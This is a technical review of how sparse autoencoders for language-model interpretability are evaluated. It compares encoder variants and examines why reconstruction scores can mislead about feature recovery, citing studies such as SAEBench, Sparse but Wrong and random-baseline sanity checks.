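hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Each latent has its own learned λⱼ between 0 and 0.999, which is unrelated to the λ in the sparsity penalty of ReLU SAEs. With λⱼ = 0, the latent has no memory and the formula reduces to an ordinary SAE. With λⱼ = 0.9, a value in the state falls by half in about seven tokens. The state starts at zero in every passage.

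Memory can add reconstruction error when a latent's direction appears or disappears suddenly, because the encoder receives only the current activation. Suppose λⱼ = 0.5 and the direction appears with strength 4, then stays at that strength for several tokens. If the encoder gives the latent the value 4 each time, the state goes 2, 3, 3.5, so the first few reconstructions are too weak. The encoder could avoid this by producing 8 on the first token and 4 afterwards, but the right value depends on the previous state, which the encoder doesn't receive. After the direction disappears, the state takes a few tokens to decay, which adds error to those reconstructions too.

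The learned values of λⱼ suggest that most latents gain little from memory. On Pythia-160M, the median was about 0.13, so only about 13% of a typical latent's state remains after one token. The slowest 5% of latents had values above about 0.44. When Luo and colleagues made all the latents share a single coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which is close to no memory. The median λⱼ rose with model size, reaching 0.34 on Pythia-12B. Memory might therefore help reconstruction more on larger models, but Luo and colleagues give no reconstruction scores for these.

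Their main comparison used 16,384 latents, k = 20 and about 500 million training tokens for each model:

| Model | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | With the 20 largest entries, Pythia-160M | With the 20 largest entries, Gemma 2 2B | Entries the decoder normally reads, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.929 | 0.717 | 19.7 |
| Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.907 | 0.694 | 19.9 |
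| T-SAE | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.922 | 0.681 | 19.9 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.921 | 0.689 | 559.5 |
| TFA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.238 | 0.294 | 3,677.5 |

The Persistent SAE scores about the same as BatchTopK, but its state contains the remains of many earlier latents, so its decoder uses hundreds of entries. This raises the same problem as TFA's predictive code, though the test with 20 entries shows that most of the extra entries contribute little.

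Luo and colleagues conclude from this test that the Persistent SAE reconstructs as well as standard SAEs when each decoder reads the same number of entries. The Pythia results support this conclusion, but on Gemma the Persistent SAE does slightly worse than Matryoshka and leaves about 10% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK. With 40 entries, its score rises to 0.718, close to its full score.

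The Persistent SAE also had slightly more newly active latents on Gemma. Its token-by-token code had an L0 of 22.6, compared with 19.7 for BatchTopK. By the GPT-4 scaling law, the higher L0 would lower the error by roughly 2%, or raise the explained variance by about 0.005. In the entry-limited test, the unrounded scores were 0.725 for the Persistent SAE's full state and 0.729 for BatchTopK's full code, so the Persistent SAE would probably be slightly behind at equal L0.

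Adding a memory to an already trained SAE didn't improve reconstruction either. Luo and colleagues took the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma and averaged its latents over time. With λ fixed at 0.5 for all latents, explained variance fell from 0.73 to 0.58, or to 0.66 with a retrained decoder. With λ = 0.9 and a retrained decoder, it fell to 0.33. When they learned a separate λ for each latent, it stayed at 0.73. The Persistent SAE adds only one parameter per latent, or 16,384 in total, which is a practical advantage over TFA.

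### Why TFA's results differ between the two studies

TFA was level with BatchTopK in Lubana and colleagues' tests, but on Gemma it left about 39% more variance unexplained in Luo and colleagues' tests. Both teams used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and trained on the same version of the Pile. Their training recipes and test texts differed:

| | Lubana and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 billion | About 500 million |
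| Learning rate | 0.001, falling to 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Warm-up | 200 updates | 1,000 updates |
| Novel code | TopK or BatchTopK | TopK, k = 20 |
| Test text | Stories, web text and code | The Pile |
| Explained variance, TFA | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Explained variance, BatchTopK | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.73 |

Both results can be correct if TFA needs more training than an ordinary SAE. Its predictive code starts to improve only after the dictionary has become reasonably good, and the division between the two codes then has to stabilise. Luo and colleagues used half as many tokens and less than a third of the learning rate, so their run may have stopped too early for this to happen. BatchTopK doesn't have to go through this process and would already have made most of its progress by 500 million tokens. Comparing the models on "an equivalent budget" of tokens can therefore favour the one that learns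 faster.

The learning rate alone could affect TFA's results. Luo and colleagues trained TFA at the same rate as their other models and report no separate learning-rate search for it. That rate is common for ordinary SAEs but may not suit a billion-parameter attention layer.

A sudden takeover by the novel code, the failure that Lubana and colleagues often saw on Llama, is a less likely explanation. If the novel code had accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, its 20 entries alone would have given almost the full explained variance. Instead, explained variance fell from 0.623 to 0.294 when the decoder used only the largest 20 entries. The predictive code was clearly contributing, but the two codes together still reconstructed poorly.

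Selecting the novel code with TopK instead of BatchTopK can't explain much either, because the two usually differ by only about 0.01 in explained variance. The choice of k could have a larger effect. With few sparse latents, TFA relies more on its predictive code, so a weak predictive code would hurt reconstruction more. Lubana and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE scored 0.79 on web text, while the later BatchTopK SAE scored 0.73 on the Pile. A higher k could be one reason for this difference, along with the longer training and the different test text.

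To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train TFA and BatchTopK on at least 1 billion tokens at the same k, search for the best learning rate for each, and publish the error at regular checkpoints. If TFA's error is still falling at 500 million tokens while BatchTopK's is nearly flat, training time explains the conflict. If the gap is just as large at 1 billion tokens, TFA's ability to match BatchTopK depends on some other part of Lubana and colleagues' training setup.

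## What a good reconstruction score does not show

Researchers train SAEs to find the features that a language model uses. They can't observe those features directly, so they measure reconstruction instead. An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without finding the features, and under some conditions, latents that don't match the features give a lower error than latents that do.

### Wrong latents can have a lower error

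Suppose a language model has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. Each has a strength of 1 when present. An SAE has two latents and can use only one per token. Each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction.

If the latents match the two features, the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. On (1, 1) it has to leave out one feature, so the squared error is 1, and the average error over all tokens is 0.4. If the first latent is instead turned toward the second feature, so that it points along (0.83, 0.55), it reconstructs (1, 0) less accurately, as (0.69, 0.46), but (1, 1) much more accurately, as (1.15, 0.77). The average error falls to 0.154.

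| Dictionary | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error | Cosine similarity of the two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.154 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The correct dictionary and the one with an error of 0.154 come from *Sparse but Wrong*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use them to show that an SAE with too low an L0 can reduce its error by mixing features. The dictionary in the last row has an even lower error because one of its latents represents both features together. But its other latent, which points along the first feature, is inactive on half of the tokens that contain that feature. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct dictionary would also reconstruct everything exactly, so mixing features would not reduce the error.

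Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated activations from five features, with two present on average, and started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four took on some of its direction, and when it tended to occur without them, they took on some of the opposite direction. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

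In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A sparsity–reconstruction curve would therefore rank the correct SAE below the incorrect one. A proof for a simplified SAE and features at right angles also shows that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k features. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully repair the latents, but starting with too high an L0 and lowering it to the true value did recover the correct features.

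Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try to estimate it using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents share components of the same features. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average jumped when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents identify a labelled concept, also worked best near that L0. They conclude that most publicly available SAEs, which often have an L0 under 100, are too sparse.

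This conclusion would affect most comparisons between encoders. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the leading variants differed clearly in reconstruction score only below an L0 of 100. If the right L0 is around 200, the variants' scores differ mainly at L0 values where a low error is least trustworthy.

But the evidence for an L0 of 200 is indirect. For one Gemma layer, the similarity measure is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. In their toy model, it fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had half as many latents as features. The argument also compares a trained SAE with a perfect one. When two SAEs are trained at the same low L0, training pushes both to mix features, so the one with the lower error doesn't necessarily mix them more.

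### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover the true features when their L0 matches the average number of features present. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 present in each activation, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

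SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can learn very different dictionaries. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained around 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%.

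Explained variance barely drops when an SAE misses rare features. In the second test, the most common features were present in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. If all features have similar strength, the rarer half together account for only about 0.7% of the variance, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and lose less than 0.01 in explained variance.

These tests may be harder than real activations in one respect, because feature directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. With 20 features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, an absent feature's direction typically overlaps with their sum by about 0.45, so the absent feature looks almost half present. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.09. But TopK's success shows that the simpler version of the task is possible.

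Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features form hierarchies and tend to occur together. Here, similarity is the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent, averaged over features:

| Encoder | Explained variance, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
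| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Explained variance is misleading as an absolute score, since an SAE that explains 80% of the variance has an average similarity of only 0.32. But it ranks the encoders almost the same way similarity does. The order is identical at k = 20, and at k = 100 the only difference is a swap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied. TopK's large lead over BatchTopK doesn't occur on language models, so these results may not help much in choosing an encoder for real activations.

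### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations. The first had fixed random decoder directions, so only the encoder could learn. The second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had fixed random encoder directions and could learn only its thresholds and decoder. An ordinary SAE should score far higher than these on any test that measures whether an SAE has learned the model's features.

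They ran the comparison with ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. These are the BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
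| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

RAVEL, the causal editing benchmark, tests whether changing some latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The researchers also asked a language model to describe latents and then predict where they would be active. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

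The paper's results don't support its claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, which goes beyond the abstract's claim that they match on interpretability, probing and editing. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one, and the frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, significantly higher probing scores in 21 and significantly higher editing scores in 20. The remaining probing and editing comparisons don't show that the scores were equal, because there were only three seeds and the results, especially for probing, varied a lot between them.

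The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these latents have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature. That rules out close alignment, but the latents can still learn a good deal about the feature. Even when the decoder is frozen, the SAE's encoder is fully trained, and probing depends only on the encoder.

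The fully frozen decoder is stronger evidence that good reconstruction does not prove feature learning, since its untrained directions explain 57% of the variance. The researchers drew these directions at random from a distribution that matched the covariance of the activations. Ordinary training may also rely on small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of one JumpReLU run, explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to where they started. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoders from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

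*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes its audit as complementary to the random-baseline results. It suggests that the tests are too noisy or too easy to reveal what training adds, which is a less damaging reading for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Usefulness on other tasks

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to find out whether better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful. Apart from reconstruction, it contains seven tests:

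| Test | What it measures | Results on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts where it is active | Improves with dictionary size, as reconstruction does |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent identifies a labelled concept | Matryoshka best at typical L0; ReLU best overall, at an L0 above 200 |
| Feature absorption | Whether latents for general concepts have arbitrary exceptions | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst; worse with larger dictionaries |
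| RAVEL | Whether edits change only the intended fact | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst; better at high L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst; worse with larger dictionaries for most variants |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves classifiers for other concepts intact | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst; better at high L0 |
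| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but spares other knowledge | ReLU comparable to the others |

ReLU SAEs reconstructed much worse than the other variants and also did worse on four of these tests. Smaller differences in reconstruction predict test results much less reliably. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK at a low L0 but did best on five tests, mostly at an L0 of 40 to 200. P-annealing beat Gated on absorption, although Gated reconstructed better. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better, but in most variants they also had more absorption and lower SCR scores.

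Matryoshka's lead is less certain than its five wins suggest. Its advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found serious faults in SCR and TPP. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during SAE training, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. On synthetic data, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

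SCR's correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features also depended on the number of latents removed. It was 0.65 with 10 removed, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues focus on results with 20 removed, which is between the 10 at which SCR was useful and the 50 at which it was misleading. TPP had almost no correlation with the true match at its usual setting of 10.

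Without SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. RAVEL's overall score hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test with new seeds. SAEBench's original single-latent probing test was noisier, and a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs could be due to chance. Matryoshka SAEs still probably have cleaner latents for the concepts in these tests. But they had the lowest similarity to the true features on SynthSAEBench, which includes the kind of hierarchy they aim to capture. Less absorption therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found more of the model's features.

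### The error is not random noise

In an early test, SAE errors changed a language model's predictions more than random errors of equal size did, but part of this gap may come from how the random errors were chosen. Suppose the later layers respond to only 100 of an activation's 1,000 dimensions. A random error would have, on average, 10% of its squared length in those dimensions. An SAE error with 30% there would have three times the effect, if the effect is proportional to the squared length in those dimensions. Activations probably vary most in directions the model uses, so an SAE's errors may also lie in those directions. Random errors with the same covariance as the SAE's errors would be a fairer control.

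The error also has structure. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, so one can largely predict from a token's activation how badly an SAE will reconstruct it.

A missing latent would produce a linear error. If the dictionary lacks a unit direction d orthogonal to all the others, the error contains (d · x)d, which is linear in x. If the encoder instead activates the wrong latents, the error depends on which latents passed the threshold, so it isn't linear. Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part includes "introduced error", which comes from the SAE itself rather than from features it hasn't learned yet. They reduced the nonlinear part using SAEs trained on earlier components of the language model.

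Linear error doesn't always come from missing directions. An SAE that reconstructed every activation x as 0.9x would have an error of 0.1x, which is linear in x even though no direction is missing. The kind of error still matters, because a larger dictionary can supply missing directions but may not stop the encoder from making mistakes.

These findings date from 2024, but the mixed results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B showed that the size of an error and its effect still don't always match in newer encoders. Measuring the effect on predictions doesn't establish that an SAE has recovered the model's features either. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with soft-frozen decoders sometimes did as well on cross-entropy as fully trained ReLU SAEs.

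### Why reconstruction is still worth measuring

Computing the reconstruction error requires only activations and their reconstructions, with no need for labelled concepts, descriptions of latents or a second language model as a judge. The error also covers everything in the activation, whereas a test based on labels covers only labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues note that their supervised tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

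Squared error is also unusually good at telling SAEs apart, partly because it fluctuated less during training than any other kind of metric in Chanin's audit. Ranking similar SAEs requires a metric with little noise, but such a metric can still be consistently wrong, as the example with two features shows.

A large reconstruction error is more informative than a small one. The frozen-encoder SAE explained only 47.5% of the variance, so it left out more than half of the variation in the activations, however interpretable its latents are. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call a good sparsity–reconstruction curve "necessary but not sufficient".

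### Checks to run beside it

- A wide range of L0, including values of 200 or more, shows whether one variant leads only where mixing features is most profitable. A sharp rise in the average similarity between decoder directions at low L0 is a warning sign.
- Frozen baselines should use the same data and settings as the new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three, repeating the runs with several seeds where possible, and reading the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so three baselines add about 36 hours for every SAE.
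- The larger probing test in SAEBench, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests that don't measure reconstruction. Differences of 0.004 with one latent, or 0.008 with five, are large enough to trust from single runs on one SAE he tested. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP.
- Tests of absorption and RAVEL are worth adding if someone will use individual latents to monitor or edit the model.
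- Decoder directions from several seeds show whether the dictionary is reproducible. The comparison needs a random dictionary of the same size as a baseline, because some latents will match by chance.
- Synthetic activations with known features can reveal failures that no test on a language model can confirm. They should include rare and correlated features, and the report should give recovery separately for common and rare ones.
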